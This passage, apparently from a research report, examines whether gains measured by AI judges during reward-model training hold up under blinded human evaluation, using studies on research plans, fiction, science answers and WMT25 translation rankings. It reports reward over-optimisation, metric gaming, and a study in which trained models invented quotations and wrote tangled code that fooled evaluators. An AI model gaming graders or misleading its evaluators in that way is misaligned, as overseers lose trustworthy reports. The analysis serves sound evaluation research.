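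A second rater on the same pair adds less information than a new pair would, because both raters are reacting to the same two answers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two raters' verdicts on a pair, then $m$ raters on each of $n$ pairs are worth about

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With $\rho=0.5$, three raters on each of 100 pairs are worth 150 votes, whereas one rater on each of 300 pairs provides 300 votes for the same effort. An experimenter on a tight budget could have several people rate a small subset, which is enough to measure agreement, and use single raters for the rest.

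### What formatting can still give away

Raters can often tell two models apart without seeing their names. The medical policies described earlier wrote answers about three or four times as long as their base models did. After ten such pairs, a rater will probably have noticed that one model writes longer answers than the other. A rater who hopes the training worked may favor the longer answers, and even a neutral rater may settle on a favorite and read less closely.

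Displaying both answers in the same typeface and setting the same length limit before the models write removes some of these clues. Stripping out headings and lists removes more, but it can also make an answer less useful, since numbered steps are easier to follow than a paragraph. One solution is to run the main comparison on the answers as users would see them, then repeat it on plain-text versions. The difference between the two results shows how much the formatting contributed.

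Experimenters can also test the blinding by asking people to guess which answer came from the trained policy. With 50 independent guesses, 33 or more correct would be unlikely by chance. But people may guess correctly because they expect the trained policy to write the better answer, so it helps to ask why they chose as they did.

### Research plans

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, for a comparison that took 225 hours of expert time. They drew 100 research goals from recent conference papers. For each goal, three experts compared a plan from the base model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with one from the trained policy. The experts had 45 minutes per comparison and scored both plans from 1 to 10 for how useful they would be to an average graduate student. They were instructed not to change these scores after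 seeing the rubric in the second part of the task.

The experts preferred the trained policy's plan in 70.0% of annotations, with a margin of 5.3 points. Its plans scored 7.89 on average, compared with 7.31 for the base model's. A score of 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes. The experts also compared the plans on five separate questions:

| Question | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|
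| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is more thorough and sound? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The human experts judged the trained policy worse on clarity and, by a wider margin, on feasibility. The feasibility result matched the scores of a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4, whose marks for cost and effort efficiency had already fallen during training while the training judge's marks rose.

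When all three experts agreed, they favored the trained policy 31 times and the base model twice. This split adds almost nothing to the 70% figure. If each expert had independently picked the trained policy's plan with a probability of 70%, all three would have agreed on the trained policy for about 34 of 100 goals and on the base model for about 3. The experts therefore agreed hardly more often than their shared preference for the trained policy would predict, although tied scores could also have reduced the number of unanimous cases. The result fits a modest advantage on most goals better than a clear advantage on 70 of them.

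The annotation guidelines label the plans A and B and describe both as AI-generated. They contain nothing about how the team decided which plan was A, so the guidelines alone don't rule out a preference for one position. After catching an annotator using a language model in the pilot, the team hid instructions in white text, such as one to include an odd phrase in the written justification. These would probably have exposed anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot.

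### Short stories

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write fiction, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge compared pairs of the policy's stories on one criterion at a time. The researchers added a new criterion to the reward every 100 steps, aiming to change the reward before the policy learned to exploit it.

Three professional annotators, all native English speakers with creative writing experience, each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained policy and the base model. They didn't know which model had written which story, and the order was random. Overall, they preferred the trained policy's story 70.5% of the time. They also preferred it on each of six narrower questions, from 61.5% of the time for coherence to 66.5% for creativity.

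The annotators agreed with each other far more than the machine-learning experts did. All three chose the same story in 70.8% of pairs, compared with about 38% expected if they had voted independently, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.548. If we use kappa to estimate $\rho$, the 1,500 votes are equivalent to about 716 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the win rate is about 67% to 74%. The annotators showed no significant preference for the trained policy's longer stories over its shorter ones.

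This study has the best blinding and the most precise result of the group. Its main limitation is that the annotators compared only the new method with the base model. Motwani and colleagues also trained a policy in the ordinary way, on absolute scores from a fixed rubric. That policy's reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate with a reference AI judge did not consistently improve. A human comparison of that policy with the base model would have directly tested whether people also see no improvement in such a case.

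### Science answers

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a training judge that needs very little compute. It is a small classifier that predicts whether GPT-4o would mark a criterion as met, based on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They then had people compare the trained policy's answers with the base model's on 100 science questions, with the names hidden and the order randomized.

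People preferred the trained policy on 72 questions and the base model on 6. They called 13 ties and were unsure about 9. The trained policy's win rate is 72% of all pairs, but it rises to 83% if ties and unsure votes each count as half a win, and to 92% if they are excluded.

The gain is large by any of these counts, but this test was easier than the other two because the policy started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without any assistant training. On one question about gas pressures, the base model repeated definitions, while the trained policy solved both parts. Such repetition can also reveal which model wrote an answer. The annotators belonged to the research team, so they had reason to hope for a gain. They also saw a reference answer and the titles of the rubric's criteria, which helped them check the science but made them less likely to notice anything the rubric had left out.

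### A weaker test

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports a blinded comparison of research reports from its trained model and DR Tulu-8B, with three evaluators judging each of 30 pairs. Because DR Tulu-8B is a different trained model, the comparison can't show how much training improved the policy over its base model. With one vote per pair, a 30-pair comparison would reliably detect only a preference of about 75% or more. The paper treats the result as a check on the direction of its automatic scores, not as an estimate of the gain.

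### Human gains and judge gains compared

Most of these studies also had AI judges compare the same two models:

| Study and measure | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, trained policy preferred | 70.0% | 51.8%, 62.2% and 80.0% (three judges) |
| Goel and colleagues, average overall score out of 10 | 7.31 → 7.89 | 6.66 → 7.46 |
| Goel and colleagues, rubric items satisfied | 73.8% → 79.8% | 25.6% → 31.4% |
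| Motwani and colleagues, trained policy preferred | 70.5% | 59.2% to 73.9% (three judges, two benchmarks) |
| Xie and colleagues, wins and losses in 100 pairs | 72 and 6 | 80 and 9 |

People and AI judges both favored the trained policy in every row, with broadly similar gains. Results depended more on which judge was used than on whether people or judges did the evaluation. For the research plans, the three judges' win rates span 28 points, and the human win rate falls within that range.

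The choice of measure matters too. On rubric items, people and judges found almost the same absolute gain, 6.0 and 5.8 points. But people were much more lenient, so the relative gain is 8% by their marks and 23% by the judges'. A headline that gives only the relative improvement would make the judges' gain look almost three times as large. (The judges' marks cover the full test set of 685 goals, of which people saw 100.)

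In Xie and colleagues' study, people gave the trained policy fewer wins than the GPT-4o judge did, but they also left more pairs undecided (22 compared with 11). The trained policy won 92% of the pairs that people decided and 90% of those that GPT-4o decided.

The judges in the table are mostly reference judges, so their agreement with people doesn't show that the scores a developer sees during training are accurate. Xie and colleagues provide a small sample of those scores. The training judge gave 32 answers from the end of training an average of 0.91, while GPT-4o gave the same policy's answers to the reserved test questions an average of 0.64. The questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that the training judge scored answers much too high, even in a run that people rated as a clear success.

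In Motwani and colleagues' method, the training reward can't measure improvement. Each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins against other stories from the same policy. As long as every comparison has one winner, those shares average one half however good the stories become, so a developer who trains this way has to measure progress by other means.

### Failures of the same test

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries, then optimised policies against it to different degrees. People preferred the new summaries when optimisation was light, but with more optimisation their preference fell, even though the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. The same method could therefore pass or fail a blinded test depending on how heavily the policy was optimised.

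*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this pattern, in which reward keeps rising while human-judged quality eventually declines, as the defining sign of reward over-optimisation. But the reward model in the 2020 experiment gave each summary a single overall score, so we can't use the exact point where quality began to decline to predict where that would happen with a modern judge that uses a rubric.

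In a recent study by Goel and colleagues, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans overall but preferred the base model's plans on feasibility by nearly two to one. If the experts had judged only feasibility, the study would have reported that training on judge scores made the plans worse. The overall preference hides this loss because the experts evidently cared more about thoroughness and meeting the requirements.

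*Echo-N1* (2025), a project on emotionally aware chatbots, describes a more complete failure. One of its reward models scored how human a reply sounded without access to the preceding conversation. The reward model did reasonably well when tested by itself, but the policy trained with it produced natural-sounding sentences regardless of whether they made logical sense. The paper gives no human win rate for this failure, so it can't be compared with the figures above.

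The medical training runs described earlier, from Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, are the most likely to fail a blinded test. AI judges without a rubric mostly preferred the base models to the trained ones, but neither study had doctors compare the answers. If doctors preferred the base model as often as Mahmoud and colleagues' AI panel did, on 78% of prompts, about two dozen pairs would probably have been enough to detect it. If doctors preferred the trained model, the result would be just as valuable, since it would show that the rubric-free judges were wrong.

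### What separates passes from failures

The successful studies did not all use a strong training judge. In the plan and story studies, the judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, and in the science study it was smaller than the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues used a strong judge, but their panel rejected the medical policy trained with it. A better judge did reduce the damage within their experiments, so judge strength helps but doesn't determine the outcome.

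Length limits probably matter more. Goel and colleagues penalised plans of more than 750 words after plans grew much longer in early runs. This stopped the policy from gaining points just by writing more, but plans within the limit still became more complicated. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the response limit hardly improved the medical answers. A checklist can still reward the wrong content even when a length limit blocks the easiest way to exploit it.

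The amount of training is another likely factor. Goel and colleagues stopped at step 100 because Claude's scores began to diverge from the training judge's at about step 120, and later plans contained more superfluous detail. The human result therefore applies to a model whose training was stopped early to avoid over-optimisation, and the same recipe might have failed at step 300.

Motwani and colleagues saw a similar turning point when they trained several models on a single criterion each. An AI judge's scores on that criterion kept improving, while its ratings of the whole story peaked at about step 100 and then fell. Their full method kept improving past 1,000 steps, which they attribute partly to the changing criteria. Stopping early does not always prevent a loss of quality, however. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the loss in appropriateness came within the first 50 steps.

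A more specific possible explanation is how the reward combines criteria. In the research-plan study, a rubric item counted only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and not being needlessly complex. In the story study, the judge had to prefer one whole story over another on the criterion in question. Both rewards make it harder to earn a point just by mentioning something. This fits the finding that grouping criteria, or giving one overall rating, reduced the loss in medicine. The science study is a partial exception because it used an ordinary weighted average and still passed, but its policy started from a raw model with much room to improve.

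Finally, stories and research plans have many good solutions and often improve with extra ideas, whereas in medical advice one misplaced reassurance can outweigh many correct facts. Goel and colleagues also trained a policy on medical research goals. Of the three judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained policy on 61% and 69% of goals, but Claude preferred the base model on more than 70%. Claude's verdict deserves less weight because it had agreed with the human majority on only half of the machine-learning plans. Still, the experts' approval of the machine-learning policy doesn't show that experts would approve of the medical one.

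The studies are too few and too different from one another to show how much each factor contributes. A better experiment would have the same raters compare the base model with several checkpoints from one run. This would show whether human preference rises and then falls as it did in 2020, and whether a reference judge detects the decline in time. Three checkpoints with 194 decisive pairs each would take 582 comparisons, well below the 1,500 that the story study collected.

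### Whether null results go unpublished

Researchers tend to run human evaluations only on policies that already look best. Goel and colleagues ran theirs once, at the end of the project, because of the cost. Xie and colleagues trained policies with five different judges and chose the one with the highest GPT-4o score for human comparison. Testing the policy trained with their 8-billion-parameter classifier would have been more informative, because the classifier gave nearly every sampled answer a perfect score, while GPT-4o gave the policy only 0.51.

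This is a sensible way to spend a small budget and doesn't involve hiding bad results, but it means that readers can learn little from published human tests about how often training on judge scores works. Withholding failed tests would bias the published results further. A team whose new method fails its human test has an obvious reason to revise the method and test again, and readers may see only the final attempt. If half of all human tests failed, and teams published 90% of the passes and 10% of the failures, readers would see nine passes for every failure.

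No one knows how common this is, because there is no complete list of the tests that teams have started. It casts much less doubt on the individual passes. If a policy were no better than its base model, the chance of a split as lopsided as 72 to 6 would be far below one in a billion, so no plausible number of unpublished attempts could explain it. Luck can't plausibly explain the 70.5% preference across 500 pairs of stories either. The raters did prefer these policies' answers, but whether they were right to do so depends on how well people judge such answers.

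## Where human ratings mislead

Human raters, like AI judges, can pass bad answers and fail good ones, so they also have a sensitivity and a false-positive rate. Measuring these rates requires tasks with known right answers that raters can't easily work out. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates human approval.

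### Approval without correctness

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced each output.

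Wen and colleagues trained one version of the reading model with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and another with a reward model that learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for the problem, 34 on average.

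| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. If it stayed exactly level, the rise in wrongly approved outputs can be calculated from the table as half the sum of the changes in the approval and error rates. This is because approving a wrong output raises both rates, while approving a right one raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. In programming, the rise is 14.35 points, which accounts for the whole gain in approval. In the first reading run, it is 10.8 points, more than the gain in approval, because the evaluators also approved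 fewer right answers. After that run, they were wrong more than half the time.

Evaluators tried just as hard when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, against 540). The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing, while the base model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs with fewer helper functions, and some of its wrong programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and false positives increased much less.

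Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. After correcting the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They describe their evidence as not comprehensive, and the other experiments still need to be corrected and checked in the same way.

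The original paper's list of training inputs for the first reading reward model includes the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. If the model didn't receive the passage, it couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so training would favor whatever sounded right.

The reply casts serious doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but less on the finding about people, since the evaluators approved more of these wrong outputs regardless of how training had produced them. When Liu and colleagues' policy fooled two AI judges, the researchers discovered the trick by reading its answers, but three minutes of reading would not have been enough to catch these wrong outputs.

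### Confident wording

The trained models in that study changed in many ways at once. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, isolated one feature, assertive wording. Hidden instructions told five chat models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. These are the shares of answers with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

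| Instruction to the model | Found by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers counted two thirds fewer errors when answers were authoritative rather than cautious, but the researchers counted twice as many. A developer who relied on the crowd workers would report that accuracy had improved when it had fallen.

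The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 answers per instruction, so each is uncertain by roughly ten points, and the doubling could be due to chance. The crowd's figure was 5 points too low on cautious answers and 22 points too low on authoritative ones, and chance is a less likely explanation for that difference (p is about 0.03 by a rough calculation). Hosking and colleagues concede that their own labels are not entirely free of bias.

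The crowd workers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of just over £13 an hour, which suggests they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

Overall ratings are vulnerable too. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, although better answers may just sound more assertive. In a separate analysis, a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal did. A policy that learned to sound certain could therefore win a blinded comparison while making more mistakes. Whether training on approval teaches this habit is less clear. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than other models of similar rated quality, but those models also differed in many other ways.

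### Experts and ordinary readers

Fiction has no answer key, and the choice of raters can change the result. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from American graduate writing programs, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Three language models did the same task from a prompt with 20 sample excerpts. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on each author's books.

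Judges then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. Three of the 28 writers and five of 131 college-educated lay judges judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work. A majority vote decided each group's result.

| Judges | Prompted models preferred | Fine-tuned model preferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 17.3% | 62.2% | 44.9 points |
| Lay judges | 56.0% | 68.9% | 12.9 points |

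The experts preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing in 82.7% of pairs, but they preferred the AI writing after fine-tuning. The lay judges chose the prompted models' writing in 56% of 150 pairs, which is within the range of chance. The paper calls this no clear preference, although its abstract says lay judges consistently preferred AI writing. The lay judges' preference for the fine-tuned model is much clearer.

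Relative to the human passages, both groups rated the fine-tuned writing higher than the prompted writing, but the apparent gain is more than three times as large for the experts. Fine-tuning may not account for all of the gain, because the prompted passages came from three models and covered 20 more authors. Still, a developer could report a small gain or a large one depending on who did the rating.

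Imperfect blinding may also have influenced the experts' first verdict. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and overly ornamental language that had helped experts tell machine writing from human writing. If the experts recognised the prompted passages as machine-written, some of the 82.7% could reflect dislike of AI rather than judgment of the prose.

### What raters expect

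Knowing which model is newer can distort ratings, even when the information is accurate. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested this by misdescribing models to some of the people who used them. Each of 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, a web page either described the model correctly or presented it as a more capable or a less capable member of its family.

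Before typing anything, people who had read the inflated description rated their model higher than those who had read the modest one. The gap was 0.43 standard deviations on a questionnaire about usefulness and ease of use, and 0.66 on one about intelligence. Using the model narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The descriptions had no clear effect on the quality of the work people produced. Moving up one level of actual capability raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006), while moving up one level in the description raised it by 0.14 (p = 0.28). Whether the model had met a participant's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two questionnaires, but the quality of their work did not.

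The failure to find a link between quality and opinion is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.30, roughly as well as one person's ratings correlated with another's. With scores this noisy, a study can easily miss a real link. The noise doesn't affect the finding that the descriptions changed first impressions, which doesn't depend on GPT-5's scores.

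Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards. This goes beyond what the experiment shows, because Chatbot Arena's votes are blind. The result is good evidence against unblinded ratings, such as those from customers who know they have the new version or staff who know which answers came from the trained policy. When blinding is impossible, they recommend measuring raters' expectations and adjusting for them. This requires only a short questionnaire, but it won't correct for expectations that raters don't report.

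### Remedies and their costs

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, paid annotators, or having several annotators judge each answer and pooling their verdicts carefully. Neither fully solves the problem. Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators, gave them practice and paid them for accuracy, yet between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the run, made more errors on the trained model's outputs. Adding raters averages out random mistakes but not shared ones, so a majority vote would probably have been wrong on many of the same items.

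Experts catch more, but they are expensive. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $75 for ten quality comparisons with written reasons. At that rate, the 194 decisive pairs needed to detect a 60% preference would cost about $1,455 with one judge per pair and $4,365 with three. Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers £0.30 per pair for overall ratings, so 194 pairs would cost about £58 at their rate.

Giving raters more time is simpler. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and took roughly 15 minutes to read, so raters with three minutes could only search for relevant parts. Letting them read the passages in full would have raised the time needed to judge 250 questions for two models from 25 hours to 125. Wen and colleagues didn't test longer limits, so the size of the benefit is unknown. But the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

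Sources help only if raters have time to use them and someone other than the model chose them. In the reading task, the trained model could select real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. An experimenter can instead prepare a short file of relevant facts for each question, or a set of tests for each program. Some programs that passed every test an evaluator thought of failed the full test sets. However, experts must prepare this material before rating begins, and it covers only the errors they anticipated.

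Evaluators can also ask raters about errors instead of an overall preference. A yes-or-no question isn't enough, because the crowd workers who missed so many false claims were already answering one. A stricter task would require raters to mark the false sentence and name a source that contradicts it. Even the yes-or-no question cost twice as much per pair as an overall rating.

When the same people mark errors and give overall scores, each judgment can influence the other. Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with one to a different prompt. Raters marked these answers as less factual, although the facts in them were no more likely to be wrong, so their bad general impression had affected their judgment of factuality. People who had just searched for errors also gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. It is therefore better to have one group mark errors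 and another state a preference.

Experimenters can also plant known errors in some answers and count how many the raters find. They can then estimate the raters' error rates and use them to correct the raters' verdicts, as they would with an AI judge. They have to plant errors in both models' answers, because a rater may catch a false claim in the base model's plain prose but miss it in the trained policy's confident prose. Planted errors may still be easier to find than the ones a model learns to make.

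The most direct check is to wait for results, such as how a research plan turns out or how patients fare after following the advice. Results don't depend on how persuasive an answer sounded, but many other things affect them, so a study has to be large. If better medical answers raised the share of patients who get the right care from 80% to 84%, detecting the change with 80% power would take about 1,450 patients in each group. None of the four rating studies here tracked later results.

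### When competent raters disagree

These remedies assume that better-informed raters judge more accurately. This is plainly true for factual claims but debatable for prose, because a lay judge who prefers an easy passage may not be missing anything.

The experts agreed with each other moderately well on quality, with a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for the lay judges. One possible explanation is that one passage really is better and experts are more likely to see it. They often pointed to the same image or the same fault when explaining their choices, which suggests that they were responding to something in the text. But shared training could produce the same agreement. These experts were aged 25 to 35, lived in the United States and had nearly all studied in the same kind of program, where they may have learned a common taste.

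The other view is that a preference holds only for the audience that expressed it. One lay judge complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for long sentences. The complaint can't be wrong as a report of what the passage was like for that judge to read, but it would be a poor answer to a different question, such as which passage sounds more like Wallace.

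Asking what would make a rater change their mind can settle much of the dispute. Someone who preferred a confident medical answer would normally change their mind on learning that the dose was wrong, so the original rating was an error by the rater's own standards. But someone who dislikes long sentences may still dislike them after learning why a writer like Wallace uses them. That preference isn't an error, and a developer should state which audience the result applies to.

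Pooling the experts and lay judges would hide their disagreement. Weighted by headcount, the 28 experts and 131 lay judges together would prefer human writing over the prompted models' writing 50.8% of the time. That looks like a tie, even though the experts preferred the human passages by almost five to one. If experts made up less than about 16% of the panel, the models would come out ahead.

A rater's standards can also shift. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which of the passages they had preferred were machine-written. One worried about having chosen readability over originality. The writer may have noticed a real flaw in the earlier judgment, or may have thought less of the passage after learning that a machine wrote it. A second round of blind comparisons with new passages would help distinguish the two, because writers who don't know the source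 should choose differently only if their standards have changed.

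## Public cases where a measured gain was reversed

In several public cases from 2025, favorable results shrank or were reversed on re-examination. In the first case, on machine translation, AI judges supplied only part of the favorable score. In the cases of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's GPT-4o, the approval came from voters and users.

### How WMT ranks translation systems

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a yearly contest that ranks systems first automatically and then by human ratings. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) told entrants in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* that the human ranking would replace the automatic one. The 2025 contest had 60 systems, too many for people to rate, so the organizers used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 per language pair for human rating.

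The automatic ranking, AutoRank, combines five scores for most language pairs. Two come from AI judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which rate each translation without seeing a human translation. The other three come from the trained metrics XCOMET-XL, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL, which are neural networks trained to predict human quality ratings, much like reward models.

If $x$ is a system's average on one of the five measures, AutoRank first rescales it as

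$$z=\frac{x-\text{median}}{Q_{100}-Q_{25}}$$

Here $Q_{100}$ is the best system's score and $Q_{25}$ is the score that a quarter of the systems fall below. AutoRank averages the five values of $z$ with equal weight and rescales the result so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets a score equal to the number of systems. Three of the five values come from trained metrics, so those metrics carry 60% of the weight.

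Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published these results in August in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. They warned that some entrants had optimized their systems for the same metrics, and that some had used the AI judges' scoring method directly as a reward.

For the final ranking, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. For two language pairs, a different scheme calculated the score from the number and severity of the errors.

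### The system that came first

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in the automatic ranking for 30 of 31 language pairs. In September, about two months before the final ranking, Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) presented this result as evidence of state-of-the-art performance.

People rated 16 of those pairs, including 15 of the 30 in which Tencent's model had come first. In the tables of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), it shared first place in only two of them, English to Italian and English to Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs. People did not rate the other 15 pairs in which Tencent's model had come first.

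Tencent had trained the model with GRPO, using a reward that included two quality scores. One came from XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of a metric in AutoRank, and the other from DeepSeek-V3, with instructions adapted from the scoring method that AutoRank's judges used. Tencent chose XCOMET-XXL partly because it correlates well with human assessments. As in the agreement studies, a good correlation before training didn't guarantee that the score would stay accurate once a model was trained to raise it.

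Other systems moved a long way too:

| Language pair | System | Place by AutoRank | Place by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 8–12 |
| English to Japanese | In2x | 2 | 9–16 |
| Japanese to Chinese | In2x | 2 | 10–13 |
| Japanese to Chinese | Kaze-MT | 4 | 8–13 |
| English to Japanese | Mistral Medium | 10 | 2–5 |
| English to Chinese | Claude 4 | 12 | 2–5 |

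The AutoRank places include only the systems that people rated, while the human places also include a professional translator's version. A range means the ratings couldn't separate the system from its neighbors in the ranking.

Kaze-MT did no training. It used existing Qwen models to generate 512 translations of each text and kept the one that three trained metrics ranked highest overall. One of these metrics was a version of MetricX-24, which is also part of AutoRank. In2x used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates many candidates and keeps the one most similar to the rest by some measure. Mistral Medium and Claude 4, which rose, were general-purpose models that the organizers simply asked to translate.

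Systems that use metrics this way don't always rank lower in human evaluation. Algharb, which also chose among candidates with minimum Bayes risk decoding and a trained reranker, ranked fourth by AutoRank in English to Chinese, but human raters put it in sole first place.

### Which automatic scores were wrong

The preliminary tables list the five scores separately, which makes it possible to compare the AI judges with the trained metrics. These are some of the results for English to Czech, where higher is better in every column:

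| System | XCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | −5.5 | 89.4 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | −6.2 | 91.5 | 83.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.576 | −6.6 | 89.7 | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 66.1 |

All three trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, but both AI judges ranked it third. The difference is even clearer for Laniqo, which had also used quality metrics to choose its translations. Among the systems that people rated, Laniqo had the second-highest XCOMET-XL score but the lowest score from both judges, and people also ranked it near the bottom.

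The rankings split the same way for English to Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT was first or tied for first on every trained metric but seventh with each AI judge. So in these two language pairs, the false lead came mainly from the trained metrics. The judges may have been less likely to overrate the model because they came from different developers than DeepSeek-V3, the judge used in training. But that can't fully explain the difference, since the model also ranked first on MetricX-24, which wasn't one of the training rewards that Tencent describes.

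The AI judges made a different mistake by ranking GPT-4.1's Czech translations in the top two, when people ranked them seventh to ninth. GPT-4.1 was one of the judges and may favor its own writing, but Command A, another judge, rated those translations even higher relative to the others.

### A falling score with another cause

The steepest falls were in Egyptian Arabic, and optimization against metrics probably explains only part of them. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Under the annotation guidelines, raters were supposed to give a translation in the wrong language a score of 0.

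Shy-hunyuan-MT averaged 3.2 points out of 100 in this pair, and Wenyiil, which AutoRank had ranked second, averaged 1.4. Gemini scored 88.4 on fiction but 0.9 on news, which suggests that it switched to the formal language for news. Kocmi and colleagues note that trained quality metrics usually receive no information about the intended target language, so they would probably miss this error. This failure resembles a gap in a rubric more than a trick the policy learned.

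First place in an automatic ranking can be misleading even when no learned judge is used. For translation into Maasai, AutoRank used only a measure of character overlap with a human translation, and Shy-hunyuan-MT came first. People scored it 4.8 and placed it sixth, although even the professional translation scored below 10.

### Before and after tuning

To tell whether tuning made a model better or worse, people have to rate the same model before and after tuning, because a change in rank doesn't show this. The organizers didn't set out to make this comparison, but they included two general models that entrants had built on, Cohere's Command A (the basis of CommandA-WMT) and Google's Gemma 3 27B (the basis of GemTrans).

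CommandA-WMT was further trained on preferences between translations and chose among up to 20 candidates with a version of MetricX. Google trained GemTrans by reinforcement learning with rewards based on translation metrics, after first training it on machine-written translations. These are some of the comparisons:

| Language pair | Model before → after | AutoRank (lower is better) | Human score |
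|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | Command A → CommandA-WMT | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| Czech to German | Command A → CommandA-WMT | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | Command A → CommandA-WMT | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |
| English to Estonian | Gemma 3 → GemTrans | 7.6 → 5.1 | 45.9 → 51.7 |
| English to Russian | Gemma 3 → GemTrans | 8.9 → 5.1 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| English to Czech | Gemma 3 → GemTrans | 9.2 → 5.1 | 75.6 → 73.2 |

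Excluding Maasai, people rated both versions in 12 of these comparisons. AutoRank improved in all 12. By the human rank ranges, the tuned version was clearly better in four, clearly worse in two, and not clearly different in six. The automatic scores therefore got the direction of the change right in some cases but didn't show when tuning hadn't helped.

These aren't controlled experiments, because the entrants also changed the training data and how the models produced their final text. The 12 results also come from only two tuned systems. People didn't rate Tencent's base model, so the contest can't show how much of Shy-hunyuan-MT's gain was real.

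### What is still uncertain about the WMT result

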